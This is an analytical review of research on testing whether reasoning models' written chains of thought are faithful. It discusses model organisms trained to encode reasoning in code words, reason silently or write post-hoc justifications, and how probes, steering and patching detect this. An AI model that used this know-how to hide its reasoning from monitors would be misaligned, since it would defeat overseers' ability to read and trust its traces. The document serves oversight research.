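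## Check the tests on models with known faults

On an ordinary model, nobody can check a verdict of "encoded" or "post-hoc", because nobody knows how the model reached its answers. Liu and colleagues therefore built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. If a test misses the known fault, there is little reason to trust it on an ordinary model.

### Three faults on three tasks

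The researchers used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, and three tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with checkable answers. The accuracies below are for Qwen3-4B, the model they used to choose the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Alternation | Find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate | 18% | 100% |
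| Calendar Arithmetic | Count business days or work out a date | 15% | 93% |
| Largest Island | Find the largest connected group of 1s in a grid | 18% | 92.5% |

For each task, they fine-tuned four versions of Olmo on 5,000 examples, each with a question, a trace and the right answer. The versions differed in their traces and also in their prompts:

| Version | Prompt | Trace in the training data |
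|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The question | A correct solution, checked with a larger model |
| Encoded | The question, the full codebook and an example of the code in use | The same solution, with numbers and key terms swapped for code words |
| Internalized | The question and an instruction to reason about a different task | A solution to a problem from that other task |
| Post-hoc | The question, its correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning | The same solution as in the baseline |

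Each task had its own codebook. For Largest Island, 0 became "plankton", 1 became "minnow", 2 became "salmon" and an island became a "reef". For Calendar Arithmetic, the digits became words for things in the sky and Monday became "sol-day".

The researchers ran the three tests before training and after 14, 30, 46 and 62 training steps. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases. For filler, they used reasoning about another task, with as many tokens as the original trace. They scored the results with log-probabilities and used Cohen's d to compare each version with the model before training.

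### What the measures showed

Overall, each fault showed up on the measure meant to detect it. As training went on, removing the trace hurt the post-hoc model's performance less, paraphrasing it hurt the encoded model's performance more than the baseline's, and replacing it with filler hurt the internalized model's performance less.

Some signals were weak or late. On Largest Island, the paraphrase test best separated the encoded model from the baseline at the early checkpoints, and the difference then shrank. Filler should have hurt the encoded model as much as it hurt the model before training, which would give a d of about zero. On Calendar Arithmetic, d was still positive at the last checkpoint, so the encoded model looked slightly internalized. On Largest Island, d was negative and only approached zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that some signals need longer training to appear and recommend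 testing at several checkpoints.

The raw averages fit the predictions less well than d does. A healthy model should score about zero on paraphrase, but on Largest Island all the plotted averages, including the baseline's, are below about −0.1. On Calendar Arithmetic, no version's average removal score is above about 0.15, the score that a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.87 would give. This is surprisingly low, because Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same task dropped from 93% to 15% without its trace. Olmo may not need a trace for these questions, or the log-probability score may not detect the effect. Measuring the untrained Olmo's accuracy with no trace would show which explanation is right.

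So the tests worked mainly as comparisons with an earlier version of the same model. A tester who has only the finished model can't make that comparison, and might wrongly conclude that even the baseline model encodes its reasoning.

### Two of the faults damaged the model

Liu and colleagues found it hard to train the encoded and internalized models without losing accuracy. Their accuracies before training and after 62 steps show how much they lost:

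| Version | Binary Alternation | Calendar Arithmetic | Largest Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97% → 97% | 95% → 91% | 97% → 99% |
| Encoded | 92% → 94% | 85% → 87% | 96% → 61% |
| Internalized | 92% → 98% | 90% → 11% | 92% → 48% |
| Post-hoc | 100% → 99% | 97% → 98% | 98% → 100% |

A model that works out answers without writing out its reasoning should still get them right. The "internalized" model got 89% of Calendar Arithmetic problems wrong, so it had mostly stopped solving them.

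The filler score can't distinguish a model that computes silently from one that guesses from the question alone, because it is based on the probability of the model's own answer, right or wrong. Suppose the right answer is 9 business days, but the model says 14 with a probability of 0.6 after its usual irrelevant trace. If it says 14 with the same probability after other irrelevant text, the score is zero, as predicted for internalized reasoning.

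The model's accuracy on Calendar Arithmetic was still 93% after 14 steps but had fallen to 16% by step 30. At first, the model probably kept reasoning about the question despite the instruction to write about something else. If so, perhaps none of the tested checkpoints had the intended fault on this task.

Binary Alternation is a better case because the model's final accuracy was 98%. But the model might have learned to answer without a trace, in which case the extra forward passes contributed nothing. Measuring its accuracy with an empty trace would test this.

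### The prompts do part of the work

Before training, all four versions are the same model, but their accuracy on Calendar Arithmetic ranged from 85% to 97%. Only the prompts or chance can explain this range, so a difference between two versions after training may also come partly from their prompts.

The problem is most serious for the post-hoc model. When the researchers removed its trace, the new prompt still contained the correct answer and told the model not to reason, so the test measured whether the model could copy an answer from its prompt, which almost any model can do. This is a useful check, because a removal test that found such a trace necessary would be worthless. But it doesn't show that the test would detect an answer the model had remembered or computed in a single pass.

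Deleting the answer from the prompt wouldn't fix this. Angdembay and colleagues had seven open models either solve a mathematics problem or justify a correct answer they were given. When they analysed the finished traces, they left out the instruction to justify the answer. That works for comparing what happens inside a model as it reads the two kinds of trace. In a removal test, however, the model would no longer have the answer and might need the trace to find it, even if the trace was post-hoc when it was written.

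The internalized model's normal trace was already filler, a solution to a problem from another task, and the substitution test replaced it with more reasoning from another task under the same prompt. A small effect was therefore likely whatever the model was computing, though the plotted averages on Binary Alternation suggest that even this swap lowered its confidence somewhat. Replacing the trace with dots or counting would have been a harder test. For the baseline, the substitution test changed the prompt as well as the trace, because the prompt now told the model to write about something else.

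The encoded model had the codebook in its prompt throughout the paraphrase test, so it could look the code up and didn't have to learn it. The code is also conspicuous, with phrases like the "reef-span" of a "tidal-binary tide-chart", while the codes that worry overseers look like ordinary prose. And a paraphraser might treat "minnow" as part of the meaning and keep it, which would leave the code intact.

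### Two printed traces

For Largest Island, Liu and colleagues print the beginning of one trace from each version at the last checkpoint. The grid in the question has two 1s side by side in the third row and 0s everywhere else, so the answer is 2. All four versions get it right, but two of the traces are poor examples of their versions' faults.

The encoded trace first describes every tile as plankton or a minnow, which is correct. It then places "a salmon and a tuna" in the first two columns of the third row. In the codebook, these mean 2 and 3, but the grid contains only 0s and 1s, and the 1s are in the second and third columns. The model may have confused the column numbers with the cell contents. It could have reached the right answer without the code, either by counting two fish or by looking at the grid in the question.

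The internalized trace is about how many swaps would make the string 101001101001 alternate. That answer is also 2, because it takes one swap of the fifth and sixth digits and one of the eleventh and twelfth. So the model may have solved the island problem silently, or it may have solved the irrelevant problem and given that answer. A tester should choose filler whose answer differs from the real question's.

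These are only two examples, but the rest would be easy to check. A program can decode every encoded trace and compare it with the grid, and discard any filler that has the same answer as the question.

### Good enough for groups, not for single traces

To see whether the paraphrase score depended on the paraphraser, the researchers tried two paraphrasers and two kinds of instruction on the encoded model. They don't give the baseline's scores for the same conditions. The last column shows what d would be if the baseline averaged zero and its scores varied as much as the encoded model's:

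| Paraphraser | Average score | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, "strength" setting | −0.048 | 0.058 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, "strength" setting | −0.037 | 0.059 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, "length" setting | −0.020 | 0.043 | 0.47 |

With a d of 0.83, about 25 traces from each model would usually be enough to tell the two groups apart. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, a random encoded trace would score lower than a random baseline trace only 72% of the time. The best cut-off, halfway between the two averages, would misclassify about a third of the traces. Liu and colleagues suggest that their measures need little enough computation to run on models in use. On these numbers, the paraphrase score might show that a model had changed, but it couldn't reliably identify which traces contain a code.

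Assuming a baseline of zero is also generous. If the baseline averaged −0.03, d in the GPT-4o-mini case would fall from 0.83 to 0.31. The sensitivity check is reported without a task name, but the task probably wasn't Largest Island, because the plotted averages for that task are much lower.

### The limits that Liu and colleagues give

Liu and colleagues say they couldn't verify that the baseline was healthy. They assumed that training on verified solutions wouldn't add faults, and note that other original models may already have some. They also warn that a missing or irrelevant trace may be more unusual for some model families than for others, so format effects could make one family's traces look more necessary than another's. Their measures involve altering a written trace, so they don't apply to models that reason in internal vectors instead of text.

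### A benchmark made from false facts

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked similar tests by changing what a model believed, rather than training it to reason badly. They then compared an explanation that matched the new belief with one that didn't.

For example, they tell a model that Rihanna is a researcher and ask whether Rihanna is a singer. The model should say no, and "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then a faithful explanation. "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" supports the same answer but doesn't match the fact the model was using. A test gets one point if it rates the matching explanation as more faithful and half a point for a tie, so random ratings would average 0.5.

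For the main results, they put the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. They scored each test by how far the probability of the model's answer fell. In the filler test, they replaced every character of the explanation with three dots, and in the removal test, they kept only the first third of the explanation.

| Average points, Qwen2.5-7B / Gemma-2-9B | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
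|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Removal of all but the first third | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

A fourth task used analogies between capital cities, but the researchers call those results unreliable because the false facts often failed to take hold.

Filler did best overall, which makes sense because the two explanations differ in content and filler removes it. Neither explanation contains a code, so a good paraphrase should have little effect on either, and the test should score near 0.5. The low paraphrase scores therefore don't show that paraphrasing fails to find codes.

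Some paraphrase scores were far below 0.5, including 0.12 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting objects. One likely reason is that a matching explanation makes the model more confident, so its confidence can fall further when the paraphrase is careless. In one printed example, the original text explained that P. G. Wodehouse had died before *The Hunger Games* came out, and the paraphrase added that the best answer was "no". The tested model had leaned towards "yes", and its confidence in that answer fell from 0.59 to 0.36, probably more because of the added answer than the new wording.

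The benchmark also shows how much the scoring rule matters. In an earlier version of the study, Zaman and Srivastava counted any change in the answer's probability, even a rise, as a sign that the model relied on the explanation. Under that rule, paraphrase was the most reliable test, and filler scored 0.28 for Gemma on fact-checking. In the published version, they count only a fall, and the same score is 0.89. In one of their examples, filler raised the answer's probability from 0.85 to 0.95, which hardly suggests that the model needed the original text.

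When the researchers counted only changed answers, filler scored between 0.44 and 0.50 for Qwen on all four tasks, no better than chance. The false fact was still in the prompt, so the model could usually answer without any explanation. These questions therefore fail the selection rule, and the benchmark mostly measures changes in confidence.

The results were also weaker with more natural text. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, filler scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Those explanations often left out the false fact, so it was unclear which explanation was faithful. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about short explanations that state the relevant fact than about a reasoning model's long traces.

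Zaman and Srivastava found that replacing the whole explanation with a single "..." usually worked better than using a long row of dots, so *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the single "...". This works well for testing whether the text matters, but not for detecting internalized reasoning.

Jia and colleagues tried several measures on two models, one known to be more faithful than the other. Removing the trace changed the more faithful model's answer probabilities less, so ranking the models by this measure would have put them in the wrong order. Their gradient-based measures, which track how sensitive the answer is to small changes inside the network, gave the right order. This is another reason not to rank different models by how much they lose without their traces.

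### What a stronger check would need

A better set of model organisms would have faults that the tester can confirm without using the test under examination.

For post-hoc reasoning, the answer should be in the model's weights and not in its prompt. A tester could pick half the questions at random and train the model to remember answers to them, including some wrong ones. Suppose the model has learned the wrong answer 412 for 17 × 24. If it writes a trace and still answers 412, the answer almost certainly came from memory. The removal test should flag only the memorized questions.

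A model used to check the tests for internalized reasoning has to be accurate while its trace contains nothing about the question. It should also clearly outperform a copy trained the same way but without filler. The small transformer that Pfau and colleagues trained on digit puzzles meets this standard. The filler in the test should differ from the filler in training.

For encoded reasoning, the model should use the code without a codebook in its prompt, and the text should look ordinary. The tester can confirm that the model reads the code by changing one code word. If "minnow" stands for 1 and "salmon" for 2, replacing "minnow" with "salmon" should change the answer predictably. This check doesn't use paraphrase, so paraphrase can't bias the result.

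The genuine baseline needs a similar check. When the tester plants a wrong step in the model's trace, it should usually follow the step or point out the mistake.

The tester should give all the versions the same prompt in each condition and measure no-trace accuracy on the tested models themselves. Some models should have a fault on only 10% or 50% of questions, because a real model might encode its reasoning only when there is something to hide. Others should develop their faults through reinforcement learning, for example under a penalty for long traces or for traces that a monitor flags. Liu and colleagues' models learned their faults by imitating examples, and faults that develop through reinforcement learning may look quite different.

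A team should also set the cut-offs before the final check. It could use some of the models for this, then diagnose new ones without knowing which fault, if any, each has. Models without faults matter as much as faulty ones, since they show how often the tests report a fault that isn't there.

Measuring a tester's success rate precisely would take many more models. Three faults on three tasks make only nine cases. Even if the tester diagnosed all nine correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate would run from 70% to 100%. All nine cases also started from the same base model.

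## Check the diagnosis against the model's internal states

The removal, paraphrase and substitution tests change the text a model reads and record how it answers. They leave some doubts that no change to the text can settle. If removing the trace does no harm, for example, the model may have had its answer before it started writing, or it may have worked the answer out in the last forward pass. A tester who has the model's weights can look inside the network instead. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which holds what the network has computed there so far. Three methods read or change these numbers:

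| Method | What the tester does | Doubt it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict the answer from activations | Whether the answer was available at a given token | Whether the model used it |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations to push them towards one answer | Whether changing what the probe reads can change the answer | Whether the same thing happens in an ordinary run |
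| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Whether the answer depends on what the network stored at a given step | Whether the model had a second route to the answer |

### Look for the answer before the trace

A model that has its answer early may still use its chain of thought. Cox and colleagues therefore used a probe to test whether the model's internal states already contained an answer, and steering to test whether that early answer affected the final one.

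They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For each of their four yes-or-no tasks, they used 500 training questions to compute the average activation before a "yes" answer and the average before a "no". The probe is the difference between the two:

w = average before "yes" − average before "no"

The closer a new activation points to the direction of w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. These are the ranges over their five models, next to the results of removing the trace:

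| Task | AUC of the probe | Correct answers changed by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% |
| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% |

The two methods agree on the first two tasks. On the logic task, removing the chain-of-thought rarely changed the answer, but the probe often failed to predict it. The models may have computed those answers in the final forward pass, or they may have computed them early in a form that this simple probe can't detect.

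The 52% comes from Gemma 2 9B on the sports task, and much of it is probably a format effect. The same model got 78% of the sports questions right when the examples in its prompt also gave direct answers. Without that result, it would look as if the model had the answer but still needed the trace, since the probe's AUC on this task was 0.96.

To steer the models, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, always pushing against the model's correct answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. But at high strengths the random vectors changed about half the answers, as one would expect from a model too disrupted to do more than guess.

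In some steered traces, the model invented facts to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the facts were correct but the conclusion didn't follow. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, they also steered the tokens of the answer itself, so the vector may simply have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer.

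They also argue that inventing a suitable false fact requires intact reasoning. That fits some of the steered traces. But in a random sample of 200, a language model judged that 108 contained false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so more than half were closer to nonsense than to a justification.

The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. A probe could predict its answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering changed those answers hardly more often than random vectors did. This could mean that the model had an answer early but took its final answer from the trace, or that the steering was too crude for this model. Either way, a successful probe alone is not enough to call a trace post-hoc.

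### Compare the probe with someone reading the trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at successive points throughout their reasoning traces. They used three methods: applying a probe to the activations so far, prompting the model to answer immediately, and giving the text so far to a second language model. The questions came from MMLU, where many need only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

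On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were usually right from the start of the trace, long before the reader could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two sets, the researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. A value near zero means that both improved at the same rate:

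| | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

So DeepSeek-R1's traces on the hard questions look genuine by this measure, while GPT-OSS 120B's are in between.

A powerful probe might solve the questions itself instead of reading the model's answer. To test for this, the researchers trained an identical probe on random labels. It got 28% right, about chance, while the real probe averaged 88% over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. A simpler probe that read one token at a time reached only 32%. Cox and colleagues could use a single token because they always read the same one, but following an answer through a long trace requires a probe that combines many tokens.

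The gap between probe and reader is harder to interpret than the probe's accuracy. The researchers told the reader not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text showed a preference, so part of the gap comes from these cautious instructions. Even when a model favours an answer it hasn't yet written down, the rest of its reasoning can still change that answer. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reached 90%, but at step 38 DeepSeek-R1 considered how the two versions differ, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option.

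Such reversals don't seem to be common on MMLU. When the researchers stopped each trace once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the same rule saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work. In the summary, they call this kind of trace "performative" to describe a mismatch, without implying deception.

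DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or changed course, with phrases like "Wait", less often in traces where the probe was confident in the model's answer throughout. The probe stayed at least 90% confident in 215 of 522 MMLU traces. The model reconsidered or changed course in 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% of the steps in the rest. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a tester can't use them to find the point where the model settled on its answer.

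### Patch a stated step towards a predicted answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used activation patching to test whether the answer depended on a particular line of the trace, which probes can't show. They gave two small Qwen3 models chains of facts about invented names, such as "The teacher of Grunkum is Plevik" and "The rival of Plevik is Dosto". A question might ask for the rival of Grunkum's teacher, which takes two hops, and the longest questions took six. The models wrote each intermediate name as a numbered step.

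To test the step that names Plevik, the researchers would:

1. Change the fact in a second copy of the prompt, so that Grunkum's teacher is Wenna, and let the model write "Wenna" at that step.
2. Save the activations at the tokens for "Wenna".
3. Return to the original run and put those activations where the model wrote "Plevik", without changing the text.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it now names Wenna's rival.

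Because the researchers know which answer to expect, they can tell a model that used the new name from one that the patch merely confused. They ran the usual text edit on the same steps for comparison:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correct answer in the right format | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Predicted answer after patching | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Predicted answer after editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |

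The controls support the result for Qwen3-4B. Patching the same activations into a random position produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases, and patching after the model had answered never did. Patching the original fact in the prompt should change the whole trace, but it worked in only 83% of cases. That is a realistic ceiling for the method, and patching the steps came close to it.

The result depends heavily on which layer is patched. The 76.9% is for layer 8 of 36, and the effect had disappeared by layer 20 because the relevant information from the step had already reached later tokens. A tester who patched only the upper layers would have wrongly concluded that the model's answer did not depend on the step.

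The method doesn't require a person to understand the step, so it could also test an encoded one. But Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only plain names in one artificial task, and other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

### Why edits and patches disagree

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. For the same steps, the model gave the predicted answer only after the edit in 111 cases and only after the patch in 14. An edited name stays visible for the model to reread, so the edit shows that the model will follow a new name, not that it relied on the old one.

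But the patch may also understate the dependence. It changes the activations at the name's tokens from layer 8 upwards, while the lower layers still hold the original name. The model then has two conflicting names and may recover the original. If the model normally finds the rival by rereading "Plevik" in the trace, its reasoning is genuine, even if a patch at one layer fails to redirect it.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite disagreement. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers and changed one number in its working, for example from 511 + 30 to 611 + 30. The next result changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum from the line before, it gave the original sum about half the time. For one of the additions, the researchers made the same change by patching. Patching in layers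 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the new number, but after patching in earlier or later layers it mostly kept to the original result.

Their explanation is that the early layers check the text for mistakes and the model stops relying on any number found to be wrong, whereas a patch in the middle layers arrives after the check. When the researchers let the model continue after an edit, it openly corrected the mistake in 73% of 60 hand-labelled traces. In others it corrected the total without mentioning the mistake. For example, it continued one edited calculation with "252 + 500 - 325" to reach the correct total of 427.

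The two studies are consistent if the result of an edit depends on how easily the model can detect it. A model that can add three-digit numbers without written reasoning can easily detect a wrong sum, but it can detect a wrong invented name only if it looks the fact up again. When edits and patches give conflicting results, the tester should therefore check whether the model corrected the edit.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied the activation of one token from a written solution into a run where the model had to answer directly. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly without a written solution, but for 99.5% of them, at least one of the many patches tried led to the right answer. A single patch in the middle or upper layers worked about 30% of the time. Patches can also disturb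 a model in other ways.

The patched tokens also may not have contained the answer. Patches from verbs worked 42% of the time and patches from the numbers in a calculation worked 13% of the time. In some patched runs, the model wrote out a full solution, so many patches may only have restarted written reasoning. When the researchers replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, the model still produced the right answer in 21% of cases.

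### Steps that look decorative

A trace can be necessary as a whole even if many of its steps do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure this step by step. They changed the numbers in one step by up to 3, asked for the answer immediately after it, and recorded how much the probability of the model's usual final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

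score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

They call a step decorative if its score is close to zero. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

This score comes from editing text, so it shares the problems of other text edits. It also measures only how a step affects the answer the model would give immediately afterward. Suppose a long solution begins with "17 × 20 = 340", and the model has a 0.4% chance of naming the final answer at that point. Changing 340 to 341 can lower that chance by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the step will probably count as decorative, even if every later line builds on it. Zhao and colleagues call their method "greedy" and warn that it may miss some causal routes.

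A check late in the trace scores close to zero because the model has already written the answer. In one example, changing the numbers in such a check shifted the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. This is good evidence that the check didn't affect the answer in that run, but it doesn't show that the model would have ignored the check if it had exposed a mistake.

Better evidence that many steps are unnecessary comes from what happened when the researchers cut them. They removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the rest. Its own traces on MATH then shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a third shorter, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but 66% is the share that remained.)

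Zhao and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between the two kinds of step. They subtracted the average activation of the lowest-scoring steps from that of the highest-scoring ones and used the difference as a steering vector. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly despite a corrupted step, adding the vector to that step made the model answer wrongly in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random vector. When the corrupted step had led to a wrong answer, subtracting the vector restored the right answer in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for a random vector.

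So whether a model uses a step depends partly on a signal that a reader can't see in the text. The signal was less specific in other models. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME problems, subtracting the vector rescued 91% of the misled answers, but subtracting a random vector rescued 77%, so a random disturbance of the bad step was usually enough. All these figures are for whichever layer worked best, so every method looks somewhat stronger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

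### A score of zero may come from the set-up

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used patching to look for models that bypass their traces altogether. They replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a run without a trace, and measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. They compared this with the fall after patching the same number of random tokens elsewhere:

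index = (fall from trace tokens − fall from random tokens) / (sum of the two falls)

The index is set to zero when the difference is negative or both falls are tiny, and it would be 1 if only the trace tokens mattered. On 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, its average over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen3-4B.

Qwen3-4B is also the model whose answers followed a patched step 76.9% of the time in the invented-names task. One reason for the contrast is that the researchers built the StrategyQA "traces" from the facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the data set, and also put the final answer in the prompt. The index therefore measures how a model uses reasoning it didn't write when it scores a given answer, so it can't show how the model uses its own reasoning.

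Another problem is that the replacement activations came from the same token positions in a shorter prompt, where the answer directly followed the question. Unlike those in the experiment with invented names, they did not come from a version of the trace with different content.

The study also reports a "near-total bypass" on ten questions about common misconceptions, but those prompts contained only the words "Let's think step by step" followed by an answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass. The result on GSM8K is more informative because the prompts contained worked solutions, although these came from the data set rather than from the model. For DialoGPT-large, the index ranged from 0 to 0.87 over 20 problems and tended to be higher on those with more calculation.

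Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low value does not necessarily mean a complete bypass, because the network may have moved the information to other tokens in an earlier layer. A tester can guard against this misreading by patching each layer separately, and by first checking that the method detects a trace the model is known to need.

### Harder questions and smaller models

Most of the evidence suggests that traces matter more when questions are harder for the model. Jia and Mu found this with planted errors, and the comparison between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond also supports this. Boppana and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and settled on its answers late in the trace, while the full DeepSeek-R1 had most of its answers at the start. Some of this difference may come from the probes,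 which trained unreliably on two of the medium-sized models.

Qwen3-1.7B seems to be an exception to the pattern. As the number of hops rose from two to six, the share of its answers that followed a patched step fell from 68% to 30%. Qwen3-4B's share stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's stated steps become decorative as the problems get harder.

Text editing scored 9 to 19 points higher than patching throughout, which means it also fell, from at least 77% for two hops to below 50% for six, so the fall isn't caused by patching alone.

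Part of the fall may reflect the model's ability to do the lookups rather than its reliance on the patched step. To reach the predicted answer, the model has to complete all the remaining lookups from the new name. If it gets each one right 85% of the time, it will complete five in a row only 44% of the time, even if it relies fully on the patched step. But many of those failures should produce an answer that is neither the predicted one nor the original, and such answers made up at most 19% of the results. So the small model likely often returned to its original answer.

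It seems unlikely that a model this small had silently worked through six lookups that a larger one does in writing. It may have gone back to the facts in the prompt after the patch, or found the answer through a shortcut, such as the order in which the facts appeared. The study can't distinguish these possibilities.

The results are easier to reconcile if we separate the questions that need a trace from those that a model can reliably solve with one. As questions get harder, a model first becomes unable to answer without a trace, and its reliance on the text should rise. Beyond some point it also fails with a trace, and the few remaining correct answers are more likely to include guesses and shortcuts. The selection rule's 90% threshold excludes those questions. Qwen3-4B came very close to that threshold, with usable runs on 90% of all questions, but Qwen3-1.7B had usable runs on only 48%.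 Repeating the patches on only the six-hop questions that Qwen3-1.7B solves at least 90% of the time would show whether its stated steps really become decorative.
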